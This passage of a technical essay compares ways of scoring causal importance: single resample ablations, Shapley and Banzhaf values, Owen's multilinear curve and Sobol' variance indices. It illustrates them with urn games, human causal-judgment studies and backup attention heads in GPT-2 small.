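When two neurons always have the same value and either is enough to produce the behavior, replacing one neuron alone has no effect, but replacing their sum does. Using the sum and difference as the variables also removes the conflict between joint and independent draws. The difference is zero on every input, so the neurons stay equal even when the sum and difference are drawn from different prompts.

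Rotation does not solve the problem in general. In the disk example from Grant and colleagues, mixing coordinates from different points can produce points outside the disk, and this can still happen after rotation because a rotated disk is still a disk. Principal component analysis finds directions that are uncorrelated across a dataset, but they can still depend on one another.

Geiger and colleagues describe two other ways of finding units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts activations into a larger number of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the activations from those features. The reconstruction is never exact in practice, so the activation changes slightly even before the experimenter replaces a feature. Distributed alignment search starts from a hypothesis about the variables a network represents. It trains a rotation so that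 swapping certain directions changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. Grant and colleagues treat swapping neurons as the special case with no rotation.

Grant and colleagues measured how far a network moves from its natural activations under three methods: autoencoder reconstruction, a version of distributed alignment search, and shifting activations by the difference between two averages. In all three cases, the altered activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural activations differed among themselves. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not by itself make the methods invalid.

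Geiger and colleagues argue that single neurons are not sufficient units, because one neuron can help represent several concepts. They also warn that directions may not always be sufficient. Some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, store information in layered "onion" patterns that no rotation can separate. They treat each way of dividing a network as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

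### Which variables people consider

The results of psychological models also depend on how someone divides the situation into variables. In the urn game under the AND rule, neither draw has an effect size above 0.61 at s = 0. If a person treats "drew two colored balls" as one event, that event coincides exactly with winning and has an effect size of 1.00. Participants in the experiments were asked about one draw at a time, which avoids this question.

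Leaving a variable out can matter as much as combining two. Someone who doesn't know about train A will attribute all of B's delays to B itself. Under the measure used by Janzing and colleagues, B's intrinsic contribution then rises from 0.06 to 0.24, which is the whole variance of C's delay.

People must leave out almost everything when they imagine alternatives. Quillien and Lucas give the example of someone whose houseplants have died. The plants would have survived if the Pope had watered them, but she probably never considers that. Their model assumes that she has already chosen a small set of relevant variables, and they leave open how people make that choice. For an attention head, an experimenter can at least try several divisions and compare the results. Psychologists have mostly tested models of human judgment on situations where they had already named the variables, nearly all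 of which were simple events that either happened or did not.

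## How many variables are replaced at once: single ablations, fixed probabilities and Shapley values

In the OR version of the urn game, the player still wins if the analyst redraws one of the two colored balls, because the other ball is enough. If the analyst redraws both, the player loses 54% of the time. The balls therefore look irrelevant or important depending on how many are redrawn. A resample ablation usually replaces one component and keeps the rest, the stability rule replaces a random number of them, and the Shapley value gives equal weight to every possible number of replacements.

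### One curve for each variable

Let v(S) be the average outcome when the coalition S keeps its actual values and the reference distribution supplies the others. In the earlier notation, v(S) is the average of f(z(x,R,S)) over R. Keeping variable i as well gains v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Now let chance pick S, so that each variable other than i keeps its actual value with probability q, independently of the others. The expected gain from keeping i is

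mᵢ(q) = Σ q^|S| × (1 − q)^(n − 1 − |S|) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of variables, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every coalition that leaves out i.

Game theorists have known this quantity for half a century. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended a game from sets of players to probabilities. His function takes each player's probability of joining and returns the expected outcome, and mᵢ(q) is its slope with respect to player i when all the probabilities equal q. Okhrati and Lipani (2020), in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, apply the same average to the features of a machine-learning model. Several familiar scores lie on or under this curve:

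- At q = 1, all the other variables keep their actual values, and mᵢ(1) is the average drop from a resample ablation of i alone on a fixed prompt. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, call this the leave-one-out contribution.
- At q = 0, everything else changes, and mᵢ(0) is the gain from keeping i alone. An interpretability researcher measures it by running the network on the donor input and restoring one activation from the original.
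- At q = 1/2, every coalition is equally likely. The result is the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power.
- The average of mᵢ(q) over all q from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes the measures with a fixed q between 0 and 1 as weighted Banzhaf values, a family with one adjustable probability.

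The claim about the Shapley value has a short proof. Let each variable arrive at a random time between 0 and 1, with all times equally likely and no influence between variables. Every order of arrival is then equally likely. If i arrives at time q, each other variable has already arrived with probability q, so the expected gain from i's arrival is mᵢ(q). The Shapley value is the expected gain over random orders, and i's own arrival time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Therefore

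φᵢ = ∫₀¹ mᵢ(q) dq.

We can check this from the weights. Integrating q^k × (1 − q)^(n − 1 − k) from 0 to 1 gives k!(n − 1 − k)!/n!, which is the probability that a particular set of k variables, and no others, comes before i in a random order.

If the variables don't interact, the outcome is a sum of their separate effects. Keeping i then changes the outcome by the same amount whichever other variables are replaced, so the curve is flat and all these scores agree.

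### The urn game at every q

Under AND, the player wins for certain if he keeps both balls, 40% of the time if he keeps only green, 10% if he keeps only blue, and 4% if he redraws both. Keeping green therefore gains 0.90 when blue stays and 0.36 when blue goes back in the box. The curves are

- AND: 0.90q + 0.36(1 − q) for green, and 0.60q + 0.06(1 − q) for blue.
- OR: 0.54(1 − q) for each ball.

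| Score | AND, green | AND, blue | AND, sum | OR, green | OR, blue | OR, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 (keep one) | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| q = 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| q = 1 (single ablation) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Total change | | | 0.96 | | | 0.54 |

The total change is the difference between the actual result and the player's chance of winning before the draw, which is 1 − 0.04 under AND and 1 − 0.46 under OR. Under AND, the single-ablation effects add up to more than the total change, because each ball gets credit for a win that needed both. Under OR, each effect is zero, because the other ball is enough to win.

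The Shapley values add up to the correct total in both games because the gains do so in each order of restoration. Under AND, restoring green first gains 0.36, and then restoring blue gains 0.60. Restoring blue first gains 0.06, and then restoring green gains 0.90. The gains add up to 0.96 in both orders, so each variable's gain, averaged over the two orders, also adds up to 0.96 across the variables.

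### The axiom that a fixed q breaks

Lloyd Shapley proved that his value is the only score that satisfies four conditions. Okhrati and Lipani list them:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total change.
- Symmetry: two variables that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores.
- Linearity: when two games are added together, so are a variable's scores.
- Null player: a variable that never changes the outcome gets zero.

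At any fixed q, mᵢ(q) satisfies the last three properties but not efficiency, because it averages the gains with weights that depend only on coalition size. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) states that all scores of this kind satisfy those three properties, and that only the Shapley value is also efficient.

Splitting the drop from joint replacements into interactions shows why. Let I_T be the part of the drop from replacing the set T that its smaller subsets do not account for. For a single variable, I_T is the ablation score. Under OR, the single terms are 0 and the pair's term is 0.54. Under AND, the single terms are 0.90 and 0.60, and the pair's term is −0.54, which corrects for the double counting.

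Replacing i brings in the term I_T only if chance also replaces every other member of T. That has probability (1 − q)^(|T| − 1), so

mᵢ(q) = Σ (1 − q)^(|T| − 1) × I_T, summed over every set T that contains i.

A single ablation has q = 1 and includes only the first term. At lower values of q, the combined scores of the members of a set T include its interaction multiplied by |T| × (1 − q)^(|T| − 1). For the scores to add up, this multiplier must be 1, which requires q = 1/2 for pairs but q ≈ 0.42 for sets of three, so no fixed q works for every game. Averaging over q turns (1 − q)^(|T| − 1) into 1/|T|, which splits each interaction equally among the set's members.

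In the two-ball game, the Banzhaf and Shapley values coincide because there are no interactions larger than a pair. They differ in Quillien and Lucas's Study 2a, which has three causes. The player drew a colored ball from each of three urns, with 5%, 50% and 95% colored balls, and needed two to win. No single draw was necessary, so every single-ablation score is zero. The Shapley values are 0.245, 0.234 and 0.020, which add up to the total change of 0.5. The Banzhaf values are 0.249, 0.238 and 0.024, which add up to 0.512.

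The Banzhaf value has an advantage when it is unclear how to divide a system into parts, because merging two variables gives a variable whose Banzhaf value is the sum of the original two. The 5% and 50% urns treated as a single variable have a Banzhaf value of 0.4875, exactly the sum of their separate values before rounding, whereas their Shapley values add up to 0.4796. An experimenter who is unsure whether to treat two heads as one unit may care more about this property than about efficiency.

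SHAP, the feature-attribution method of Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, rests on axioms similar to those for Shapley values. Under one of them, consistency, a feature that contributes at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another must score at least as high in the first model. Lundberg and Lee said that consistency made the symmetry axiom redundant, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample and proves uniqueness with symmetry included.

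### Where the stability rule fits

When someone judges one cause, the other causes vary exactly as they do in mᵢ(q) with q = s, because the stability rule keeps each exogenous variable with probability s. In Quillien and Lucas's experiments, the best-fitting s was 0.73, which lies between the Banzhaf value (q = 0.5) and a single ablation (q = 1). The Shapley value has no counterpart to s because it weights every q equally.

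mᵢ(s) does not model people's judgments, even though it uses the same backgrounds as Quillien and Lucas's model. Under OR, both balls get the same score at every q, although people give the rarer ball less credit. In Study 2a, the 5% urn's score exceeds the middle urn's by 0.0225(1 − q), so the 5% urn ranks first at every q below 1 and in the Shapley value. Quillien and Lucas found that people rated the middle urn highest. Their model predicts this because it also standardizes the effects.

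When there are many variables, fixing q keeps the share left intact within a narrow range. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If each of the 143 heads other than the one being measured stays intact with probability 0.73, the number that stay intact averages 104 and falls between 94 and 115 in about 95% of runs. The Banzhaf value almost never includes a network with more than 90 of the 143 intact. The Shapley value gives every number from 0 to 143 the same probability, so it includes both lightly and heavily damaged networks. An estimate of s from games with three urns is weak evidence about which of these states matter in a model.

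### Interactions hidden in a single swap

Under OR, the green ball behaves like a backup component. Its score is zero when the blue ball stays and rises as the blue ball becomes less reliable. Backup heads in language models produce the same pattern.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped activations in both directions between two prompts and showed that a component's measured effect includes its interactions with the rest of the network. In a transformer such as GPT-2, information can bypass any component because each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input.

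If we treat the component and everything that bypasses it as two variables, their two swaps give the endpoints of the curve. The usual swap, which replaces the activation in a run on the first prompt, gives m(1), and the reverse swap, which restores it in a run on the second, gives m(0). Their interaction effect is m(1) − m(0), which is −0.54 for either ball under OR and 0.54 under AND.

They tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts about names. The first prompt in each pair was a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The second prompt repeated no name. The score was how much more strongly the model predicted the right name than the wrong one.

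One head that copies the right name to the output had an effect of 2.575 in the reverse swap, the largest of all 144 heads. In the usual swap its effect was 0.294, and it ranked twelfth. Four backup heads with a similar job ranked between 4th and 12th in the reverse swap, but between 15th and 128th in the usual swap. Keeping only the heads with the highest single-ablation scores would miss some of the heads best able to produce the answer.

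The reverse swap misses different heads. Nine heads that help the model notice the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 with the usual swap, but only one did with the reverse swap. These heads pass information to later heads, so restoring one alone on a prompt without a repeated name has almost no effect.

For a component and its bypass, the Shapley value is the average of the two swaps' effects. The name-copying head would get 1.43, and a head that matters only alongside others would get half its usual score. The average assigns credit to both kinds of head but doesn't distinguish between them.

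Interactions between groups of heads can reverse the sign of an effect. Replacing the 26 heads of the published circuit for this task lowered the right name's lead by about 4.8, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since replacing them lowers the lead by 1.44. Once the circuit has been replaced, replacing them as well raises the lead by 1.08, so they were pushing the model toward the wrong name. As a group, their Shapley value is the average of 1.44 and −1.08, or 0.18. This is a correct share of the total change, but someone who saw only 0.18 would think these heads did very little.

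Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that the interaction can be no larger than the product of how far the component's activation moves, how far the bypassing information moves, and the curvature of the later layers. If the later layers are linear over the relevant range, there is no interaction. The bound explains why swaps between nearly identical prompts produce little interaction. Some benchmarks use small transformers compiled from known programs, and in 99 of 129 such programs the interaction was practically zero for every component. A method could therefore do well on these benchmarks without being able to handle interactions.

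### Finding a backup that has not yet acted

*Conditional Co-Ablation* examines the effect of removing a task's main heads. In GPT-2 small, the right name normally leads by 2.57. Setting the three main name-copying heads to zero reduces the lead only to 2.29, because eight backup heads increase their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads while holding the backups at their original outputs lowers the lead by a further 0.57. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

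The paper proves that some backups are impossible to detect in the intact model. A dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activation, the same local derivative and an ablation effect of zero, and differ only after another component fails. The paper therefore measures each candidate's effect twice, with the main heads in place and with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. This growth is the sum of all the interaction terms above that link the candidate to the removed heads.

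This ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance. In the paper's main comparison, the best score obtained using only the intact model was 0.665. When the experimenters instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. The method's result therefore depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much their removal disrupts the model. The circuit and the full model respond differently to losing the main heads, and adding the ranking's top eight heads to the circuit reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24.

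The method requires the main heads to be identified in advance. Random coalitions don't, but they may rarely remove the right heads together. Suppose that a backup acts only when all three main heads are gone. If each head is kept with probability q = 0.9, all three are removed in about one run in a thousand, and at q = 0.73 in about one in fifty. The Shapley value averages over random orders in which components are added, and in a quarter of these the backup is added before all three main heads. It can therefore detect a deeply redundant component that a high fixed q would almost always miss.

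Whether a head counts as a backup also depends on the experiment. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three heads labelled as backups had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were replaced. When the main heads were replaced, a fourth head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and a fifth went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. They used activations from a second prompt, while *Conditional Co-Ablation* set heads to zero and measured changes in the whole output distribution. Zeroing a head may make other heads compensate more than replacing its activations with those from another prompt, but neither study isolates that difference.

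### The cost of trying every coalition

Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, applies the Shapley value to the parts of a network by averaging each component's effect over many coalitions. Much of the recent work on redundancy instead examines how that effect varies between coalitions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents itself as part of this work, along with that of Vaidyanathan and colleagues and a 2026 method by Potito Aghilar and colleagues that separates redundancy from synergy.

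Computation is one obstacle to using the Shapley value on networks. An exact calculation needs the outcome for every coalition, and 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ coalitions. Experimenters usually sample orders instead. They start with every head replaced, restore the heads one at a time in random order, and record the gain at each step. One order takes 145 runs and gives one gain for every head, the same number of runs as ablating each head once. But a single order gives a very noisy estimate. A hundred orders take 14,500 runs for one prompt, and halving the remaining error takes four times as many orders.

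The choice of donors adds more noise. Merrick and Taly point out that methods often average over a small sample of references without reporting the uncertainty this creates. They calculate the Shapley values separately for each reference so that they can give confidence intervals for the average.

Okhrati and Lipani use Owen's integral to sample coalitions instead of orders. They choose evenly spaced values of q, keep each feature with probability q, and average the gains. In an improved version, they also use the opposite of each sampled coalition, with the kept and replaced features swapped. On neural networks trained on two datasets, their estimates varied less than those from the same number of sampled orders.

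In *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) calculate the ends of the curve, q = 0 and q = 1, exactly and sample only between them. They use 11 or 21 values of q and about five coalitions per feature in total, on datasets with up to 121 features. Independent draws at a given q cluster around the average coalition size, so they sample more evenly across sizes and then reweight the results to correct for this.

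Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, has a formula similar to Owen's integral. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the method moves every feature gradually from its reference value to its actual value and adds up the feature's effect along the way. Halfway along the path, a variable has a value midway between the two, which for the urn game would mean half a green ball, whereas in Owen's integral it has its actual value half the time.

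### Whether the axioms make a score explanatory

Kumar and colleagues accept the uniqueness proof but deny that it shows Shapley values explain a model. Among other things, they question the additivity part of the linearity axiom. Adding two games has no obvious meaning when explaining a single prediction, but without additivity, other scores would also satisfy the remaining axioms. They concede that additivity is useful in a linear model with independent features. There, the Shapley value is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, which most people would find sensible. Without additivity, a score could give every relevant feature an equal share.

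They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for some nonlinear models. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features whose averages are zero. If their actual values are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5, although one feature is a hundred times larger than the other. But the two features get equal scores at every q, not just with the Shapley value, because replacing either one makes the average output zero.

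The objection to averaging is that each gain v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) corresponds to a different contrastive question, and people find some contrasts more relevant than others. Kumar and colleagues describe a beetle whose wings grow long at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. They cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's view that people prefer necessary causes. On this view, the temperature is the better explanation, and dividing the credit among all three factors doesn't give people the explanation they want.

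If both mutations are present and the reference beetle has none of the three factors, the Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. Single ablation gives the temperature 1 and each mutation 0, as Lipton would recommend. The example therefore supports single ablation, which is one choice of q, over the Shapley average. But an experimenter who used only single ablations would conclude that neither mutation mattered, even though the beetle would have had normal wings without both.

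Kumar and colleagues also warn against treating a score as advice on how to change an input. If a model's output is 2 − (x − 1)² and x averages 0 with a variance of 1, someone with x = 1 gets the highest possible output, so any change to x would lower it. Yet her Shapley value is 2, which might suggest that raising x would help. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP results and trusted them too much when deciding whether a model was ready for use.

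Merrick and Taly propose letting the person asking choose the references, which makes the contrast explicit. Kumar and colleagues call the result a slightly different contrastive explanation. They note that it requires someone to specify a reference distribution and can still test the model on unrealistic inputs. They add that the effect of changing one feature from its actual value to the reference value is only one of the gains that the Shapley value averages.

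Naudot and colleagues give the axioms a smaller role, as guarantees of how a score will behave, for instance that it will ignore irrelevant features. The user has to decide which guarantees the task requires. Efficiency matters much more for dividing a prediction among its inputs than for deciding which attention heads to study next.

An experimenter can report mᵢ(q) at several values of q instead of only its average, the Shapley value. Owen sampling already estimates these values, so reporting them takes no extra computation. A curve that rises with q indicates a component that mostly works together with others, and one that falls indicates a component that others can replace. Opposite interactions can still cancel out in the curve, so identifying the components involved requires removing particular groups.

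## What is calculated from the resampled runs

Replacing values and rerunning a system produces pairs of results. The analyst then turns these pairs into a score, and the choice of score can determine which variable ranks highest.

In Study 2a by Quillien and Lucas, the player needed two colored balls and drew three, from urns with 5%, 50% and 95% colored balls. Someone who imagines other rounds with s = 0.73 will imagine colored balls from these urns in 74%, 87% and 99% of them. Suppose that in each imagined round we redraw one ball with those same probabilities, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. All the scores in this table come from the same pairs of rounds:

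| Score | 5% urn | 50% urn | 95% urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average drop when the first ball was colored | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| Average squared change | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.009 |
| Average change per unit change in the draw | 0.145 | 0.263 | 0.322 |
| Effect size | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Each urn comes first in at least one row. The top row is zero throughout, although every ball sometimes decides the game.

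### Why the average change is zero

Gains and losses cancel on average for continuous variables too, not just binary ones. Let C be the variable we resample, C′ its new value, W everything else that affects the outcome, and f(C,W) the outcome. Assume that C is independent of W, and that C′ is drawn from the same distribution as C, independently of both C and W. Resampling changes the outcome by f(C′,W) − f(C,W).

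These assumptions are symmetric in C and C′, so swapping the two leaves every probability the same but reverses the sign of the change. The average change therefore equals its own negative, so it must be zero.

The average change is zero for any rule f, however much the variable matters. Suppose one component is the only route from a network's input to its output. Resampling it gives exactly the output the network would produce on the donor prompt, yet the score for "Rome" changes by zero on average over the dataset.

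When C and W are correlated, as they usually are in a network, the average need not be zero, but it is still a poor measure of importance. For example, two heads might each be on for half of all prompts and be in the same state on 90% of them. If the network answers "Rome" only when both heads are on, resampling one head lowers the frequency of that answer from 45% to 25%. If the network answers "Rome" when at least one head is on, resampling raises the frequency from 55% to 75%. The size of the change in both cases, 0.20, is the covariance between the heads, which resampling removes. If the heads were independent, the average would be zero in both cases.

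### Dividing by the change in the cause

Dividing by the change in the cause prevents the cancellation, but the ratio is undefined when the new value equals the old one. The formula in Quillien (2020), *When do we think that X caused Y?*, divides by the number of simulated pairs and does not cover this case. The *Supplementary Information for 'When do we think that X caused Y?'* excludes pairs in which the cause stays the same and divides by the number that remain.

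Counting undefined ratios as zeros instead of leaving them out can reverse a ranking. In the two-box urn game, a redraw changes the first ball's color in 18% of pairs and the second's in 48%. Under the AND rule, counting the undefined ratios as zeros gives scores of 0.11 for green and 0.12 for blue. Leaving them out gives 0.61 and 0.25, which agrees with people's preference for the rarer ball.

Quillien's proof that the effect size equals a correlation covers only causes and outcomes with two possible values. The two measures can differ for continuous variables, such as a neuron's activation. Suppose that a cause follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the outcome is its cube. The average ratio is 2, while the slope of the best-fitting line is 3. The algorithm gives an effect size of 0.52, but the correlation is 0.77.

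The two differ because the algorithm gives every pair the same weight, whether the cause changed a little or a lot. Weighting each pair by the square of the change in the cause would restore the correlation. For a network, the experimenter has to decide whether small changes in an activation should count as much as large ones.

### Squaring the change or measuring a loss

Squaring also stops gains and losses from canceling. If the outcome is a win or a loss, the average squared change is the share of pairs in which the result flips. For a continuous outcome, squaring gives extra weight to large changes. A component that moves the output by 1 on every prompt has an average squared change of 1. A component that moves it by 10 on a tenth of the prompts and does nothing on the rest has an average squared change of 10, although the average size of its change is also 1.

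Squaring removes the sign, so a head that promotes an answer and a head that suppresses it can get the same score, even though their effect sizes would have opposite signs.

A loss measures how far a prediction is from a target. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* uses the intact model's prediction as the target and mentions the correct labels as a common alternative.

Scoring against the correct labels and scoring against the model's original answers can give opposite results. Suppose "Rome" is the right answer on half of the prompts, and a faulty head makes the model choose wrongly every time. After resampling, the model is right half the time. The error rate against the correct labels falls from 1 to 0.5, so the head looks harmful. The error rate against the model's original answers rises from 0 to 0.5, so the head looks important. An experimenter might reasonably report both results,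 since the head controls the answer and makes it wrong.

Data scientists use a similar score called permutation importance. They shuffle one feature's values among the cases in a dataset and measure how much the model's loss increases. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that this increase equals the average squared change in the output if the loss is squared error and the model predicts perfectly. The faulty head shows why the condition of perfect prediction matters.

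Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have a version of permutation importance called mean decrease accuracy. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found that the main software packages define it differently. The versions approach different values as the sample grows.

### Sobol' indices

Engineers faced the same choice of score in sensitivity analysis, the study of which inputs to a simulation matter most. The field relies heavily on indices that the mathematician Ilya Sobol' introduced in the 1990s. Li and Janson count his work among the early uses of resampling to measure the importance of input features.

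The indices divide the variance of the output into parts. Each variable has a part for its effect alone, and each group of variables has a part for the effect its members have only in combination. In the urn game under AND, the variance of winning is 0.0384. The green ball alone accounts for 37.5% of it, the blue ball alone for 6.25%, and their interaction for the remaining 56.25%.

A variable's first-order index is the share of the variance it accounts for alone. Its total index adds the shares from every interaction it takes part in. Green's first-order index is 0.375, and its total index is 0.375 + 0.5625 = 0.9375. *Sobol' Indices* (2016), by the statistician Art Owen (not the game theorist Owen who extended games to probabilities), explains that engineers consider a variable important if its first-order index is large, and unimportant enough to hold fixed if its total index is small.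 *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) applies both indices to machine-learning models.

For a cause that either happens or does not, both indices come from the same quantity. Let r = f(1,W) − f(0,W) be the effect of switching the cause on against one particular background. If the cause is independent of the background, then

first-order index = (average of r)² × σ²(C)/σ²(E),

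total index = average of r² × σ²(C)/σ²(E).

The first line is the square of the effect size. The expected outcome has one value if the cause happened and another if it didn't, and these differ by the average of r. The variance of the expected outcome is therefore the square of that average times σ²(C). Dividing by σ²(E) gives the share of variance the cause explains alone.

The second line differs only in squaring before averaging. Borgonovo and colleagues propose an index of this kind for continuous features, which averages squared ratios of change and then standardizes them. They calculate the ratios over short steps between neighboring values to avoid creating unrealistic inputs.

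The order of squaring and averaging matters most when a cause has opposite effects in different circumstances. Suppose two switches control a staircase light, which is on when they are in the same position. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Flipping either switch always changes the light, turning it on half the time and off half the time. Each switch therefore has an effect size of 0 but a total index of 1. Someone who relied on effect sizes alone would conclude that neither switch affects the light.

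A resample ablation with a squared score estimates the total index, whether or not the cause has only two values. With the background fixed, the first and second runs are two independent draws from the same distribution. The average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. Averaging over backgrounds gives

average squared change = 2 × σ²(E) × total index.

For green under AND, this is 2 × 0.0384 × 0.9375 = 0.072. Direct calculation also gives 0.18 × 0.40 = 0.072, because a redraw changes the first ball's color in 18% of pairs, and the change affects the result only when the player also has a blue ball, which is 40% of the time.

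The ranking also depends on which output the experimenter measures. Art Owen gives the example of a simplified flood model with eight inputs. The dyke's height has an index of 0 when the output is the river's height, which the dyke does not affect. Its index rises to 0.28, second only to that of the river's flow, when the output is the amount by which the water overtops the dyke.

### A Shapley value between the two indices

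First-order indices usually add up to less than the whole variance because they omit interactions. Total indices usually add up to more because they count each interaction more than once. Under AND, the two balls' first-order indices add up to 0.4375 and their total indices to 1.5625. Song, Nelson and Staum say in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* that analysts often use both kinds of index because neither deals adequately with interactions.

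In 2014, Art Owen proposed a Shapley value for variance. The worth of a coalition is the variance its members explain, and for independent inputs the Shapley value splits the variance from each interaction equally among the variables involved. The variables' Shapley values always add up to the total variance. Green's Shapley value under AND is 0.375 + 0.5625/2 = 0.656. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) restates this theorem for neural networks.

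These three scores lie on a curve like mᵢ(q). The curve shows how much more variance we can explain by learning variable i if we already know each of the other variables with probability q. For green under AND, it is 0.375 + 0.5625q. At q = 0, the curve equals the first-order index, or the squared effect size. At q = 1, it equals the total index, which a single resample ablation estimates. Its average over q is the Shapley value. Because no part of the variance can be negative, the curve never falls as q rises, so the Shapley value lies between the two indices.

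This order can fail when variables are correlated. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show that extending the variance decomposition to correlated variables can give negative importance to a variable that affects the output, ranking it below one that has no influence. Their Shapley value is never negative, but it can be positive for a variable the function does not use.

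The earlier network answers "Rome" whenever head A is on and ignores head B, but the two heads have a correlation of 0.8. A alone explains all the variance in the answer, and B alone explains 64% of it, so the Shapley value is 0.68 for A and 0.32 for B. Owen and Prieur defend sharing credit this way in the extreme case where each variable determines the other, because the output is then a function of either one. Sharing credit is sensible if the purpose is to predict the answer, but B should score zero if the purpose is to find out which head the network uses.

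Resampling B independently of A gives that zero. Borgonovo and colleagues note that the average squared change under independent draws is zero exactly when the model does not depend on the feature. But when variables are correlated, this average no longer gives the classical total index, which requires drawing the new value from cases that match on everything else. Resampling A independently changes the answer in 50% of pairs. Drawing the new value of A only from prompts with the same value of B changes it in 18%, because B nearly determines A.

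### The two-box game under every score

All of these scores are easy to calculate for the urn game when s = 0 and the balls are independent:

| Score | AND, green | AND, blue | OR, green | OR, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average squared change | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.108 | 0.432 |
| Effect size | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| First-order index | 0.375 | 0.063 | 0.130 | 0.783 |
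| Shapley value of the variance | 0.656 | 0.344 | 0.174 | 0.826 |
| Total index | 0.938 | 0.625 | 0.217 | 0.870 |
| Shapley value of the win | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The effect size reproduces both abnormal inflation and abnormal deflation, but the Shapley value of the win reproduces only the inflation, because under OR the two balls get equal credit whatever their probabilities.

The Shapley value of the variance, however, does show abnormal deflation, so averaging over orders does not by itself make credit equal under OR. The two Shapley values differ because this one divides the variation across all possible rounds, while the other divides the result of a single round in which the player drew both balls. Under OR, a likely blue ball accounts for most of that variation, since whether the player draws one usually determines whether he wins.

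Psychologists had already proposed something close to a Sobol' index in 2018, when Morris and colleagues introduced a measure of causal strength called SAMPLE. Quillien showed that SAMPLE equals the square of the effect size when the outcome cannot happen without the cause, so in those cases it is the first-order Sobol' index. For green under AND, it is 0.375. SAMPLE is zero when the cause was not necessary in the actual situation, so neither ball gets any credit for an OR win with both.

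Quillien also tested whether people judge each ball relative to the other. One version of his model converts the two effect sizes into shares by raising e to the power of each and dividing each result by the sum of both. Green's share is 0.59 under AND and 0.37 under OR. This version fitted the AND ratings marginally better than the plain effect size did, and the OR ratings clearly better.

The exponential formula turns a score of 0 into 1 before dividing, so a ball that makes no difference still gets a share. It therefore did not reproduce some details of the OR ratings, such as the finding that when green was certain, people's ratings of green no longer depended on how likely blue was. Dividing each effect size directly by their sum does reproduce this, because blue then has an effect size of 0 and green gets the whole share. In the standard game, direct division gives green 0.71 under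 AND and 0.29 under OR. Direct division cannot be exactly what people do either, because they very rarely give a cause no credit at all.

Some of the OR evidence is also weaker than the AND evidence. People gave green more credit when blue was less likely, but Quillien describes this effect as relatively weak and due mostly to cases where blue was certain. The effect did not appear in an earlier, smaller study where no cause was certain.

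### Three urns and two winners

With three causes, the Shapley value and the effect size rank different causes first. In Study 2a, the Shapley value of the win is slightly higher for the 5% urn than for the middle one, while the effect size is highest for the middle urn, which people also rated highest. The difference between people's ratings of the 5% and 95% urns was not statistically significant.

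Each Shapley value here is the product of two numbers. One is the chance that a redraw gives a black ball, and the other is the chance, averaged over q, that exactly one of the other two balls is colored, so that this ball decides the game:

- 5% urn: 0.95 × 0.258 = 0.245
- 50% urn: 0.50 × 0.468 = 0.234
- 95% urn: 0.05 × 0.408 = 0.020

The effect size also multiplies the chance that the ball decides the game by a factor that depends on how likely the ball is, namely the ball's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of winning, which is the same for all three urns. In both calculations, the 5% urn's ball decides the game a little over half as often as the middle urn's. The Shapley value multiplies the 5% urn's chance by nearly twice as much as the middle urn's (0.95 against 0.50), but the effect size multiplies it by only 1.3 times as much (0.437 against 0.342), so standardization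 puts the middle urn first.

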